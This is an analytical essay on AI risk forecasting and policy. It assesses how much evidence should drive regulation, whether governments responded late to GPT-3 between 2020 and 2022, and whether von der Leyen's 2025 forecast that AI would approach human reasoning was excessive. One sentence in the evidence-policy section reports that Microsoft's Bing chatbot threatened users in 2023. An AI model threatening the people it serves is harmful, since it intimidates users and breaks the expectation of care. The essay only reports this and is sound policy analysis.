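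One proposal begins with both political parties agreeing that the blame game does damage. Agencies would then score their analysts' numerical forecasts, and rival camps would agree in advance on tests of their views. Analysts would estimate the probability, p, and elected politicians would decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Ministers would then answer for how they value the harm and the cost in the action threshold. A minister who thinks a 1 per cent chance of disaster is intolerable should defend that position in public rather than press analysts for a higher figure.

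Some analysts raise the figure without being asked, on the grounds that underestimating an enemy is worse than overestimating one. Tetlock and Mellers call this the "I-made-the-right-mistake" defence in a companion chapter, *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (2011). But a minister who receives 55 per cent when the analyst believes 5 will adopt the licensing scheme by mistake. The formula already includes the size of the loss, so inflating the probability counts the loss twice.

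According to the chapter, sound predictions can also look wrong because somebody acted on them. The millennium computer bug is a disputed example. If a monitoring unit helped prevent an AI accident, critics might cite the lack of accidents as evidence that the unit was excessive. The reviewer would have to estimate what would have happened without the unit.

### Rewarding good reasoning or accurate forecasts

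Judging officials by what they knew and how they reasoned is a form of process accountability, as opposed to outcome accountability, which judges them by results. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) compared the two in a ten-month forecasting tournament that began in August 2014. The 1,850 participants answered up to 137 questions, such as whether a European Union country would report a case of Ebola by the following June.

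All the forecasters received the same training in forecasting before Chang and colleagues randomly divided them into three groups. The outcome group was judged only on accuracy. The process group was judged on its methods. Half of each score came from habits such as updating often and linking to sources, and half came from other forecasters' ratings of the written reasons. The hybrid group was judged equally on accuracy and process.

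The researchers used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst. When they averaged the forecasts within each group, the outcome group scored 0.28, the hybrid group 0.30 and the process group 0.33. The outcome group's lead over the process group grew during the season. Differences between individuals were smaller, and individuals in the hybrid group did about as well as those in the outcome group.

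The process group explained itself better. Readers changed their own forecasts 10.6 per cent of the time after seeing one of its comments, compared with 9.9 per cent for the hybrid group and 8.2 per cent for the outcome group. These changes improved their accuracy 85 per cent of the time, whichever group had written the comment.

A separate group that wasn't held accountable for anything did much worse, scoring 0.41, but Chang and colleagues caution that its members were not well matched with the other forecasters. The group had also received no training, but that probably doesn't explain the gap, since untrained forecasters who were held accountable for accuracy scored 0.27.

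This result does little to weaken the case for ignoring outcomes when judging an official. The tournament scored people on many questions that soon had clear answers, so luck largely evened out, while a critic of an AGI forecast has one question, which may stay open for decades. Chang and colleagues also tested predictions, not decisions, so their experiment can't show whether ministers choose better policies when voters judge them by results. The experiment supports scoring officials on many short-term forecasts, such as next year's benchmark results, and examining their reasoning on AGI. The hybrid group's results suggest that a government could do both without losing much accuracy.

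### How much evidence an action needs

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on advanced AI, describes an "evidence dilemma" for officials who must act before the evidence is clear. Acting early may produce useless or harmful policies, while waiting may leave society exposed. People disagree about which error governments should do more to avoid.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton want governments to stop basing policy on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count similar past cases, as insurers do with drivers' accidents, but human extinction by AI has no similar cases. The second is to calculate the risk from a model, as scientists do for asteroids using physics and the record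 of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable model of AI. The third is personal judgement, which is worth trusting only if the forecaster has a good record on similar questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record could be long enough to test forecasts of very unlikely events. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who is equally good but never gives a figure below 1 per cent. Telling the two apart with 95 per cent confidence would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under the Brier score. When the possible loss is very large, action can be justified even at probabilities below 1 per cent. If the loss were £10 trillion instead of £10 billion, the licensing scheme would be worth its cost at any probability above 0.05 per cent. The decision would then depend on whether the true chance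 was 1 per cent or one in a million, and no track record could show that a forecaster can tell the difference.

Their other argument is about legitimacy. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, and they hold that it shouldn't base those restrictions on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a later essay by the same two researchers, adds that a policy's effects can be as uncertain as the risk. For example, limiting who may build advanced AI might make disasters more likely by leaving everyone dependent on a few systems that share the same flaws.

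Governments can still act under this position. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, and they favour measures that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible. A group of 17 researchers led by Rishi Bommasani asked for a high standard of evidence only where a policy is "highly committal". That is close to the argument from reversibility, which holds that a measure that is hard to undo needs a better reason.

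Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high standard of evidence can prevent the evidence from ever appearing. Companies hold much of the information and choose what to release. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. Lawyers advise firms against recording dangers in writing, because the documents may be used against them in court. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and an unprecedented disaster doesn't appear in the data until it happens. A government that waits for proof under these conditions can learn little from the lack of it about whether the danger is real.

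Casper and colleagues base their solution on a distinction between limits on what developers may do with AI and rules about how they work, such as registering large models, reporting accidents and protecting whistleblowers. Weak evidence can be a fair reason to postpone the limits, but they think it is a reason to adopt the rules, because the rules produce the missing evidence and cost much less. They answer the objection that such rules would lead to heavier regulation by saying this would happen only if policymakers found the new information persuasive.

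Some of the historical examples that Casper and colleagues use are open to hindsight bias. They recall a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence, and the nine successful flights that preceded the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Both cases are memorable because the danger was real. A fair test would include occasions when people demanded evidence about a danger that did not appear. Casper and colleagues also call the burden of extra paperwork practically negligible beside the risks of AI. But they should compare it with the part of the risk that the paperwork would remove, which they don't estimate.

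The two sides agree on the need for better evidence. *AI as Normal Technology* also recommends "evidence-seeking policies", including accident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that carefully designed policy can speed up the science that later decisions depend on. Both sides could therefore support something like the monitoring unit. They disagree mainly about measures like the licensing scheme when the possible loss is enormous and the measure would take years to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build up their general ability to absorb shocks and respond as AI develops. That approach works badly against a danger that only a slow, specific measure could prevent. But without good evidence, officials can't know that they face such a danger, or that the measure would reduce it.

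Unreliable probabilities can still settle some decisions. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AGI by 2030 a 1 per cent chance and experts gave it 9 per cent. Even if AGI were sure to bring the £10 billion loss, both figures would be far below the licensing scheme's threshold, so an official could have rejected the scheme without deciding which group to trust. The monitoring unit's 2 per cent threshold lies between the two figures, so that decision would have depended on which group the official trusted. Uncertainty doesn't automatically favour inaction. As one reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out, when the risk can't be estimated, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary.

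Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests reporting ignorance separately from probability. Imagine a die with a star on one face, two blank faces and three faces that nobody has seen. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six. Someone who extrapolates from the three visible faces will say one in three, but that figure doesn't show how much is unknown. Lohn advises policymakers to also ask how strong the evidence is that a given AI risk will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

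The amount of evidence behind a forecast can change which action is best. One official may say 5 per cent because there is strong evidence that the loss is unlikely, and another because there is hardly any evidence. Both forecasts fall on the same side of the action threshold, but the second official has more to learn, and so has a stronger case for a monitoring unit and for measures that the government can cancel.

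## Were officials late between 2020 and 2022?

A government is late with a measure such as a monitoring unit only if somebody could have thought of the measure in time and the evidence supported a belief above the measure's threshold. A reviewer can check both conditions for the period between January 2020, when OpenAI published its scaling laws, and 30 November 2022, when it released ChatGPT. Four official texts from 2021 record what governments thought about AGI and about general-purpose models such as GPT-3, which have many different uses.

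### Three American and British texts

The US Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018, and the commission published its final report in March 2021. Its leaders, Schmidt and Work, were alarmed about AI in general, and wrote in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that Americans had not yet grappled with how profoundly it would affect their economy, security and welfare. But the commission was thinking mainly of existing kinds of AI and of competition with China. In the chapter *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, it described AI to date as having "narrow and deep competencies" that differed fundamentally from human abilities.

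NSCAI had been blunter in a draft it circulated in January 2021. It described AGI as the goal of taking AI beyond narrow expertise, and wrote that "breakthroughs are decades away and in no way guaranteed". It still wanted the United States to study and work towards such systems. If "decades" is read as 20 years, as with the White House's forecast, the chance of a breakthrough by 2036 is about 4 per cent. Critics should attribute that figure only to the draft, since a draft is not a commission's settled view.

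A careful reader could have noticed a weakness in both the draft and the final report at the time. In both, the commission wrote that five years earlier few people would have predicted systems whose prose was almost indistinguishable from a human's, and it cited the GPT-3 paper. That surprise was a reason to be less sure about the next twenty years, yet the draft stated its forecast without qualification. In a footnote, the commission also wrote that current machine learning systems were trained for narrow tasks, generalised poorly and needed large amounts of labelled data. That was fair for most AI then in use, but two footnotes later the commission cited the GPT-3 paper, which described a model that had learned from unlabelled text and attempted many tasks after seeing a few examples.

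The National Intelligence Council, which produces long-range analysis for US intelligence, publishes a *Global Trends* report every four years. In *Global Trends 2040*, also from March 2021, the council wrote that its goal was "not to offer a specific prediction of the world in 2040" but to help people prepare for several possible futures. The report listed runaway AI among the man-made threats to human survival but gave no date or probability for AGI. A critic therefore can't call its forecast late, and would have to argue that it gave the possibility of AGI too little space.

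Britain went furthest in treating AGI as a real possibility. The UK government's *National AI Strategy*, published in September 2021, conceded that AGI "may seem like a science fiction concept" and that AI's promises had always been "about 20 years away". But it took what it called a firm stance that officials should watch the technology closely and "take seriously the possibility of AGI". It cited Dafoe and Russell's 2016 reply to Etzioni to show that the worry was not confined to the fringes of the field.

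The British text gives no date or probability for AGI either, so nobody can score it as a forecast. But in it the government promised to set up "medium and long term horizon scanning functions" within six months, by March 2022, to make itself more aware of AI safety. The government also promised more precise and timely monitoring of AI progress, and said it would treat both narrow and more general AI as a top-level security issue.

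### How the AI Act came to cover general-purpose models

The fourth text was a draft law, the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed on 21 April 2021, eleven months after the GPT-3 paper. The proposal contained no forecast of AGI and no rules for general-purpose models. It sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, so a system for ranking job applicants would count as high-risk and a spam filter would not.

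That approach works badly for a model with no particular purpose. A small firm that built a recruitment tool on GPT-3 would have had to meet the high-risk requirements, including those on the quality of training data it had never seen. OpenAI, which had chosen the data, would have had no such duties as long as it did not market the model for recruitment.

The Commission's drafters could have seen this problem by April 2021 without any view about AGI, because OpenAI had been offering outside developers access to GPT-3 since June 2020 and other companies were building it into their products. In the drafters' defence, they had been consulting on the law since February 2020, before GPT-3 existed, and they had included a way to add new high-risk uses later. But adding uses to a list would not have moved any duties to the maker of the underlying model.

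Member states noticed within seven months. In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing the negotiations in the Council of the EU, circulated a compromise text with an article that in effect exempted general-purpose AI systems. Selling one would not by itself bring a company under the law, and whoever adapted it to a regulated purpose would carry the duties. France took the chair in January 2022 and reversed this in May, proposing that makers of general-purpose systems should meet some of the high-risk requirements if others might use their systems in high-risk ways. The Council adopted a version of that idea on 6 December 2022, saying it wanted to share responsibility fairly between the companies that make general-purpose systems and those that build on them.

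ChatGPT had been out for six days by then, so its release can't be why the Council had changed the draft, though it probably led to much of what followed. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for separate duties on the makers of "foundation models", and the final law of 2024 has a chapter on general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, about 32 times as many as GPT-3's.

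The Commission's proposal was therefore late in one respect, and the evidence dates from 2020 and early 2021. The delay probably did little damage, because the law was years from taking effect and the Council proposed a remedy 13 months later.

### A monitoring scheme that governments could have adopted

In August 2021, a month before the British strategy, Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge and Jack Clark of Anthropic, an AI company, published *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. The paper gave a detailed plan for governments to continually measure what AI systems can do, a step that a modest belief in AGI would support. Whittlestone and Clark wrote that governments already tracked inflation and traffic this way but learned about AI mainly by convening experts, which was too slow and irregular.

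They wanted officials to test AI products already on sale for harms such as bias, follow research through published papers and benchmark scores, and judge how mature AI was in fields that mattered to policy. They suggested using published papers to estimate how much compute each new result had taken and what it had cost. They also cited the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues as a sign that officials could partly predict the abilities of systems nobody had yet built.

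Under the scheme, governments would begin with small pilot projects, such as a competition to find weaknesses in widely used image-recognition systems, and could pay universities or companies to do some of the work. The scheme had a precedent in Gender Shades, a 2018 research project which found that commercial face-analysis systems worked less well for some genders and skin types. IBM responded by updating its system, and in 2019 the US standards agency, NIST, tested more than a hundred face recognition systems for similar flaws.

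Monitoring would also have guarded against exaggerated forecasts. Whittlestone and Clark describe a contest that Amazon held from 2015 to 2017 for robots that could pick items off shelves. As they understood it, Amazon dropped the contest because the robots had improved more slowly than the company had hoped. A government watching such results would have had reason to expect less of robotics.

Whittlestone and Clark said that governments should examine what any customer could buy and should not seek privileged access to companies' internal work. Their scheme would therefore have given a government a good account of GPT-3 but no warning of a model still in the laboratory. The paper came out in August 2021, so nobody can use it to show that officials were late before then. For earlier dates, critics have to rely on vaguer advice, such as the White House's own 2016 recommendation that officials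 track AI milestones.

Governments eventually built something similar. In April 2023 Britain announced a taskforce on foundation models with £100 million of initial funding. It became the AI Safety Institute that November, the same month the United States announced its own institute at NIST. These bodies concentrated on the most advanced models, and the British one obtained access to some before release, so their work was narrower but deeper than the 2021 scheme. Reporting by companies took longer. Five years after the original proposal, *The Closing Window* (2026) was still urging governments to make developers report their models' capabilities, accidents and stocks of hardware. The paper also acknowledges that benchmarks often miss important abilities, which limits what any monitoring unit could have learned.

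Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments ignored them, companies would come to know far more than officials, new products would catch policymakers by surprise, and hurried, poorly informed laws would follow. The rush to regulate foundation models in 2023 fits this prediction fairly well, although the Council's earlier work on the AI Act does not. Whittlestone and Clark also expected private companies to fund monitoring that served narrow commercial interests. Outsiders did fill much of the gap in monitoring, but the largest supplier of measurements in Costa's 2026 audit was METR, a non-profit.

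### The case for the officials

Specialists at the time were not far ahead of the officials. AI researchers surveyed in 2019 and 2022 gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by about 2060. In 2021 AI100's *What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, part of a long-running study of AI based at Stanford, classed all the leading applications as narrow but noted that many researchers were pursuing something more general. The link between lower loss and useful ability was also unproven.

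Even people who worried about AGI disagreed about whether governments were neglecting it. Gooen (2021), in *Why don't governments seem to mind*, asked why officials were so calm about companies that openly said they were building AGI. Haydn Belfield, who worked on AI policy, replied that transformative AI was several decades away and that governments would pay more attention as it approached, as they had with nuclear and biological weapons. A commenter who worked in data science said they had met nobody outside one small community who expected superintelligent machines within decades.

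Jackson Wagner pointed out in the same discussion that AGI was one of many ambitious promises. Companies were also planning to colonise Mars, replace national currencies and generate almost free power by nuclear fusion. Governments had not reorganised themselves around those plans either. An official without technical staff could not easily tell which of these projects deserved attention, and the long record of failed AI predictions made this harder.

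David Manheim added that outsiders could mistake legal restraint for indifference. The US defence department is not allowed to publicly interfere in domestic business, and the FBI can enforce only existing laws. Agencies that can write new rules were drafting some for particular uses of AI. The lack of public statements about AGI is therefore weak evidence of what officials believed.

The pandemic is a strong excuse for June 2020, when ministers in most countries had little time for anything else. It is a much weaker excuse for September 2021, because by then the British government had written an AI strategy of more than 60 pages and the European Commission had drafted an AI law. Officials were paying attention to AI, so it is fair to judge them by what they did with that attention.

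### The case against them

The warnings were easy to find. Gooen noted that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had been a bestseller in 2014 and that Bill Gates and Elon Musk had spoken about the danger. Some warnings went straight to officials. NSCAI invited comments in May 2020, the month of the GPT-3 paper, and that September it received *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020) from GCRI, FLI and CHAI, three organisations that work on catastrophic risks and the safety of advanced AI.

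Publicity alone doesn't make a warning credible, since fusion companies had plenty of it too. Probabilities are a stronger argument. Another participant in Gooen's discussion, Greg Colbourn, cited an estimate by Holden Karnofsky, who ran a large grant-making foundation. Karnofsky gave transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, more than a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2036. Colbourn put the median estimate at three to four decades, so he and Belfield roughly agreed on when it was most likely to arrive. They disagreed about whether a one-in-ten chance within 15 years called for preparation now. Belfield expected governments to respond as AGI came closer, but he didn't account for how long it takes to recruit people who can test AI. He did agree that people should be more concerned.

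When the forecaster Peter Wildeford asked Gooen in that discussion what it would look like if governments did care, Gooen listed public discussion of AGI by politicians, official reports on possible scenarios, early legislation and the hiring of specialists. The British government had published its views on AGI three months before and had promised to assess the long-term risks. Gooen was writing mainly about the United States, but his complaint was already out of date as a description of all governments. It was still unclear whether Britain would keep its promises.

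The strongest argument against the officials is that the case for monitoring AI did not depend on AGI. A later UK government paper on five scenarios for AI in 2030 explains that a model's risks come from what it can do and how people use it, so it can be disruptive without matching humans at everything. Facial recognition, deepfakes and biased software were already causing trouble in 2021. A unit that studied them would have had the staff to study GPT-3 as well.

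### How much weight GPT-3 deserved

The disagreement about belief is over the likelihood ratio for GPT-3. For example, an official might have given AGI by 2036 a 5 per cent chance in May 2020 and kept that estimate after reading the paper. The example for action is the invented £10 million monitoring unit, which is justified if the chance of the £10 billion loss is at least 2 per cent. If AGI would cause that loss in one case in five, the chance of AGI must be at least 10 per cent to justify the unit.

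| Likelihood ratio for GPT-3 | Estimate the official should have reached | Staying at 5% | Monitoring unit, on AGI grounds alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5.9% | Defensible | Not justified |
| 2 | 9.5% | Too low by almost half | Just short |
| 4 | 17% | Late | Justified |
| 10 | 34% | Very late | Justified |

The verdict on the unit changes at a ratio of about 2.1. An official who started at 20 per cent, the top of the fairest range for the 2016 White House letter, should already have wanted the unit before GPT-3 appeared. The £1 billion licensing scheme is not justified at any ratio, because it needed a 50 per cent chance of the loss, and the chance would be only 20 per cent even if AGI were certain.

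Surveys of AI researchers provide an estimate of the likelihood ratio that specialists were using. In 2016 their answers implied a 22 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2036. Six years without it should have lowered that to about 17 per cent, but the 2022 survey implied 19 per cent. The difference corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 for everything that happened in those six years, including GPT-3. This estimate is rough because the two surveys questioned different people, but it suggests that an official who barely reacted to GPT-3 responded much as a large part of the profession did.

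The profession may have reacted too little, but a ratio as high as 4 is hard to justify from what people knew in 2020. It would mean, for example, that a model like GPT-3 had an 80 per cent chance of appearing by then if AGI was coming by 2036, and only a 20 per cent chance if it was not. Yet companies were likely to build larger models in either case. NSCAI's surprise at the quality of the prose doesn't show that the ratio was high, because the result could have been surprising whether or not AGI was coming by 2036. GPT-3's new abilities, such as arithmetic, were still some evidence that it was, so a ratio between 1.2 and 2 seems fairest.

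If AGI were the only reason to have the unit, that would leave the sceptical official slightly below the threshold for having it. But if testing face recognition and other existing products had repaid half of the unit's cost, its net cost would have been £5 million, and the chance of AGI needed to justify it would have fallen from 10 to 5 per cent. The official's old estimate was already 5 per cent, so any increase would have justified the unit. If the other work had repaid the whole cost, the unit would have been worth having whatever anyone thought of GPT-3.

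### The verdict at three dates

In June 2020 a reasonable official could have put the chance of AGI by 2036 anywhere from 5 to a little over 20 per cent. The GPT-3 paper had been out for a month, its results were mixed, and specialists had hardly begun to discuss them. This was enough to justify asking one or two technically trained people to follow the largest models and report every few months, but not enough to justify creating a new institution in the middle of a pandemic. Officials who had done nothing by then were not late, although the US government had less excuse than others, given its own 2016 recommendation.

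By September 2021 the range of reasonable beliefs was much the same. GPT-3 had pushed it up slightly, and the pause in compute growth had pushed it down. The draft's "decades away" was still a fair summary of the median expert's view, but it left out the one-in-ten chance of a much earlier date. Governments now had a workable plan for monitoring, however. A £10 million monitoring unit would have added less than half a per cent to the £2.3 billion the UK government had spent on AI since 2014. Britain made roughly the right promises within a month of the plan's publication, so it was not late at that point, but a government that had not considered monitoring at all was beginning to be late.

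By October 2022, however, a sceptic still at 5 per cent was late, though not by much. Chinchilla and Google's surprising MATH score had both come out that year. If the two results together had a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, a sceptic who started at 5 per cent should have reached 9 to 14 per cent, depending on the weight given to GPT-3. Superforecasters were at least as sceptical, giving AGI by 2030 a 1 per cent chance.

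The case that officials acted late is stronger at this date. Fourteen months had passed since Whittlestone and Clark's paper and seven since Britain's own deadline for horizon scanning, and the taskforce that would test advanced models would not be announced for another six months. A pilot project would have been worth its cost even given what cautious forecasters believed. Britain was on its third prime minister of the year, but this political turmoil is a weak excuse because a pilot project didn't need a prime minister's decision.

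OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but did not release it until March 2023. Officials can't be blamed for failing to detect a secret model, which they could not have found by monitoring public products. But they knew that AI companies test models for months before selling them, and they could easily have asked those companies what unreleased models they had.

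## Was the European Commission's 2025 forecast excessive?

In November 2025, a group of 73 scientists asked Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to retract a forecast about AI that they considered hype. She had made the forecast in two sentences of a speech about money on 20 May.

### The wording of the forecast

The EU sets its budget for seven years at a time. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), she said that during talks on the present budget in 2019 and 2020, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

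Von der Leyen used AI as one example of why the next EU budget should leave more room for surprises. The EU had committed 90 per cent of its budget in advance and kept less than 4 per cent flexible, but since 2020 it had needed money for the pandemic, the effects of the war in Ukraine, floods in Italy and an earthquake in Croatia. She added that it was "simply impossible" to know how far innovation would have gone when the next budget runs out. This was an odd remark to make straight after a forecast for the following year.

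The forecast is a prediction because she said what the Commission expected, not just what it was preparing for. Its end date is 31 December 2026, and "expect" implies a probability above 50 per cent. The predicted event is much vaguer than the date. AI could approach human reasoning without reaching it, and reasoning is only part of what AGI would have to do.

Critics often overstated von der Leyen's claim. The following week, a columnist for TechCentral.ie wrote that she had said AI would reach human levels of reasoning in 2026. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) used similar wording in November. The headline of Combs (2025), *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, went further by referring to superintelligence, which she had not mentioned.

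Von der Leyen had spoken about the same subject twice before, so a reviewer can follow her statements over 18 months. She gave *Remarks of President von der Leyen* (2023) at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety and *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025) in Paris.

| Date | What she said | Latest date implied | Whose view |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | She did not know how close reasoning machines were; some said five years | November 2028 | "Some", while others disagreed |
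| February 2025 | "Some expect models that will approach human reasoning within a year's time" | February 2026 | "Some" |
| May 2025 | "Now we expect this to happen already next year" | December 2026 | "We" |

Between February and May 2025, she pushed the deadline back by up to ten months but expressed more confidence in the forecast, now presenting other people's expectation as the Commission's own. She gave no reason for the change.

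### Whether the Commission had ever expected 2050

The Commission's main public texts on AI from the budget years do not support her recollection. The Commission gave no date for human-like reasoning in its February 2020 white paper on AI. An expert group it had appointed wrote in April 2019 that general AI still faced many open problems, including common-sense reasoning, but gave no date either. An internal note might contain the 2050 figure, but until the Commission produces one written in 2019 or 2020, a reviewer should treat the figure as a memory, not a past forecast.

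The date is close to what AI researchers expected. In the late 2019 survey, they gave an even chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, and the most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's older survey had said 2050. She may have meant the experts of the time when she said "we".

Hindsight bias doesn't easily explain the figure. It usually makes people remember a forecast as closer to what they now believe, and this one was 24 years away from the current belief. But the example was meant to show a contrast, and a distant date made that contrast more striking.

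### What the Commission said it relied on

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission for the documents behind the forecast. According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech*, an Italian news report, the Commission took about three months to answer. The Commission cited its staff's professional knowledge and a review of scientific literature, and it named four people. One was Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The other three run companies that sell AI or the chips for it: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

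In some of their best-known public statements, all four were more cautious or less specific than the Commission. On the day of the Paris speech, Amodei wrote that AI might match "a country of geniuses" by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. Huang said in March 2024 that AI would pass any human test within five years. Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, but named no year. Bengio told US senators in 2023 that human-level AI could be a few years or a few decades away. The Commission may have had other remarks in mind, but these statements gave a range of dates.

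The reply also raised a doubt about when officials had collected their sources. RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT* reports that the ICCL noticed at least one link in the reply had come from ChatGPT and complained to the European Ombudsman. The Commission answered that its staff use AI under guidelines and always with human oversight. The link suggests that someone may have assembled part of the list after the ICCL asked for it, though it doesn't show that the sources were wrong. Any sources added then can't explain what von der Leyen believed in May. Drafts of the speech and briefing notes from before 20 May would show whether officials already had these sources.

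### The scientists' letter

The ICCL published the scientists' open letter on 10 November 2025. A week later it had more than 200 signatories, working in Europe, the UK and North America in fields from computer science to psychology and sociology. *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), a Czech blog post, quotes the opening, in which they call the forecast "unscientific and inaccurate" and describe the executives' claims as marketing "driven by profit-motive and ideology rather than empirical evidence and formal proof". They named Amodei, Huang and Altman as her sources but left out Bengio, the only one of the four who doesn't run a commercial company.

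RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reports that the scientists asked von der Leyen to retract the statement, diligently evaluate AI companies' marketing claims and seek impartial scientific evidence. A Commission spokesperson denied that the Commission was forecasting human-level AI for 2026. The spokesperson said its point was that AI was advancing faster than earlier forecasts had implied, and that planning should cover different scenarios.

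The spokesperson's statement would have been sensible in May, and it is literally consistent with the speech, since approaching human reasoning is not the same as human-level AI. But it replaced a prediction with a planning assumption six months after the speech, so a reviewer should judge the Commission by its original words.

Shrishak and Birhane (2025), two of the signatories, argue in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* that the speech was part of a pattern. They quote the Commission's AI Continent plan of April 2025, which describes coming models as "expected to unlock a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence". The quoted phrase gives no date, and "towards" commits the Commission to very little, so it adds almost nothing to the charge about 2026. It does show that the budget speech was not just a speechwriter's mistake.

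### What anyone could have known in May 2025

The evidence for rapid progress had become much stronger since 2022. OpenAI and others had begun training models to work through problems in steps before answering. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored about 76 per cent on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles on which GPT-4o had scored 5 per cent. The first full *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chaired and to which the EU had nominated an adviser, was published in January 2025. Its experts could not agree whether progress over the coming months and years would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid.

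METR's March 2025 study is the closest thing to a measured trend. The length of the tasks, mostly in software, that leading AI models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019, to around 50 minutes. At that pace, it would double three more times in the 21 months to December 2026, to a little under seven hours. If the doubling time halved, it would double six times, to about 53 hours. An official could therefore have expected AI by the end of 2026 to have a 50% success rate on software tasks that take a person anywhere from about a working day to more than a working week.

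Other results from the same month gave reason to doubt the forecast. In a survey by a panel of the AAAI, an AI professional society, 76 per cent of researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Another team tested leading models on the 2025 US Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs, and every model in its first round of tests scored below 5 per cent.

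| Date | Evidence | What it supported | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | Survey of 2,778 AI researchers | A 10% chance by 2027, and 50% by 2047, of machines that beat people at every task | The even-chance date had moved 13 years in a single year |
| December 2024 | o3 on ARC-AGI | Very fast gains on some reasoning tests | Whether the gains extended beyond puzzles |
| January 2025 | *International AI Safety Report* | Preparing for several speeds of progress | Which speed was most likely |
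| March 2025 | METR's task lengths | Day-long software tasks by the end of 2026 | Reliability, and work outside software |
| March 2025 | AAAI panel | Doubt that scaling alone leads to AGI | When AGI might come by other methods |
| March 2025 | US Mathematical Olympiad | Doubt that models could reason rigorously | How long the weakness would last |

The last doubt weakened within days, when a newer Google model scored about a quarter of the marks on the same problems. This was still before the speech, so a careful official would have known both results.

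### Judging the date

Whether 2026 was too early depends on what it means to approach human reasoning. The probabilities below are rough judgements based on the record as of May 2025.

| Reading of "approach human reasoning" | Fair probability by the end of 2026 | "We expect" |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores close to skilled people on many hard reasoning tests | Well above 50% | Sound |
| AI reasons about as reliably as a competent person in most office work | 10–30% | Excessive |
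| AGI | Below 10% | Very excessive |

On the most generous reading, the 2026 date was sound, but her comparison with 2050 was not. The word "this" in the second sentence refers to the event in the first, so both dates must be for the same event. If she meant high scores on hard tests, 2026 was reasonable, but informed people had not expected this to take until 2050. In 2021, Steinhardt's forecasters already expected AI to solve half of a set of competition mathematics problems by 2025. If she meant something close to the human-level machines of the expert surveys, 2050 was a fair summary of past opinion, but 2026 was far too early. The 24-year difference comes from using the harder event for the old date and the easier one for the new date.

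Bayes' rule gives the size of the change she was claiming. Suppose the Commission had thought in 2020 that the event had an even chance of happening by 2050, with the same risk every year. In May 2025, the chance of it happening by the end of 2026 would have been about 3.6 per cent. Raising that to 50 per cent takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 27. Progress over those five years was impressive, but the researchers surveyed in late 2023 had already seen GPT-4 and still gave machines that beat people at every task only about a 10 per cent chance by 2027. Most of the evidence for that harder event would have had to come from the 18 months after the survey, and the *International AI Safety Report* shows that specialists disagreed about where that evidence led.

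### Judging the confidence and the sources

The forecast's confidence is easier to fault than its date. In February von der Leyen had attributed the expectation to "some", which was accurate because some people did expect such models within a year. If she had repeated that wording in May, her example would have worked just as well and the scientists would have had little to object to. Changing "some" to "we" was excessive because it turned a disputed view into an official forecast when a report with an EU-nominated adviser described experts as divided.

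Company executives can give officials useful information because they see models months before anyone else does. But people who sell AI have a reason to call it powerful whether or not it is about to become so. Suppose an executive would predict near-human reasoning 90 per cent of the time if it were close and 70 per cent of the time if it were not. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1.3, so one prediction would raise the probability that it is close from 10 per cent to 12.5 per cent. Three such predictions would raise it to 19 per cent if they were independent, but these were not, because the three men follow the same research and do business with one another.

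Bengio's name strengthens the list, and the scientists should have mentioned him. But it doesn't justify the forecast, because the report he chaired supported a range of possibilities. The Commission could have cited that report, METR's trend and the surveys, which were all public and together were stronger evidence than what it named. Under the *Bolitho* test, an opinion must have a logical basis. This evidence provides one for the easier reading of the forecast but not for the harder one.

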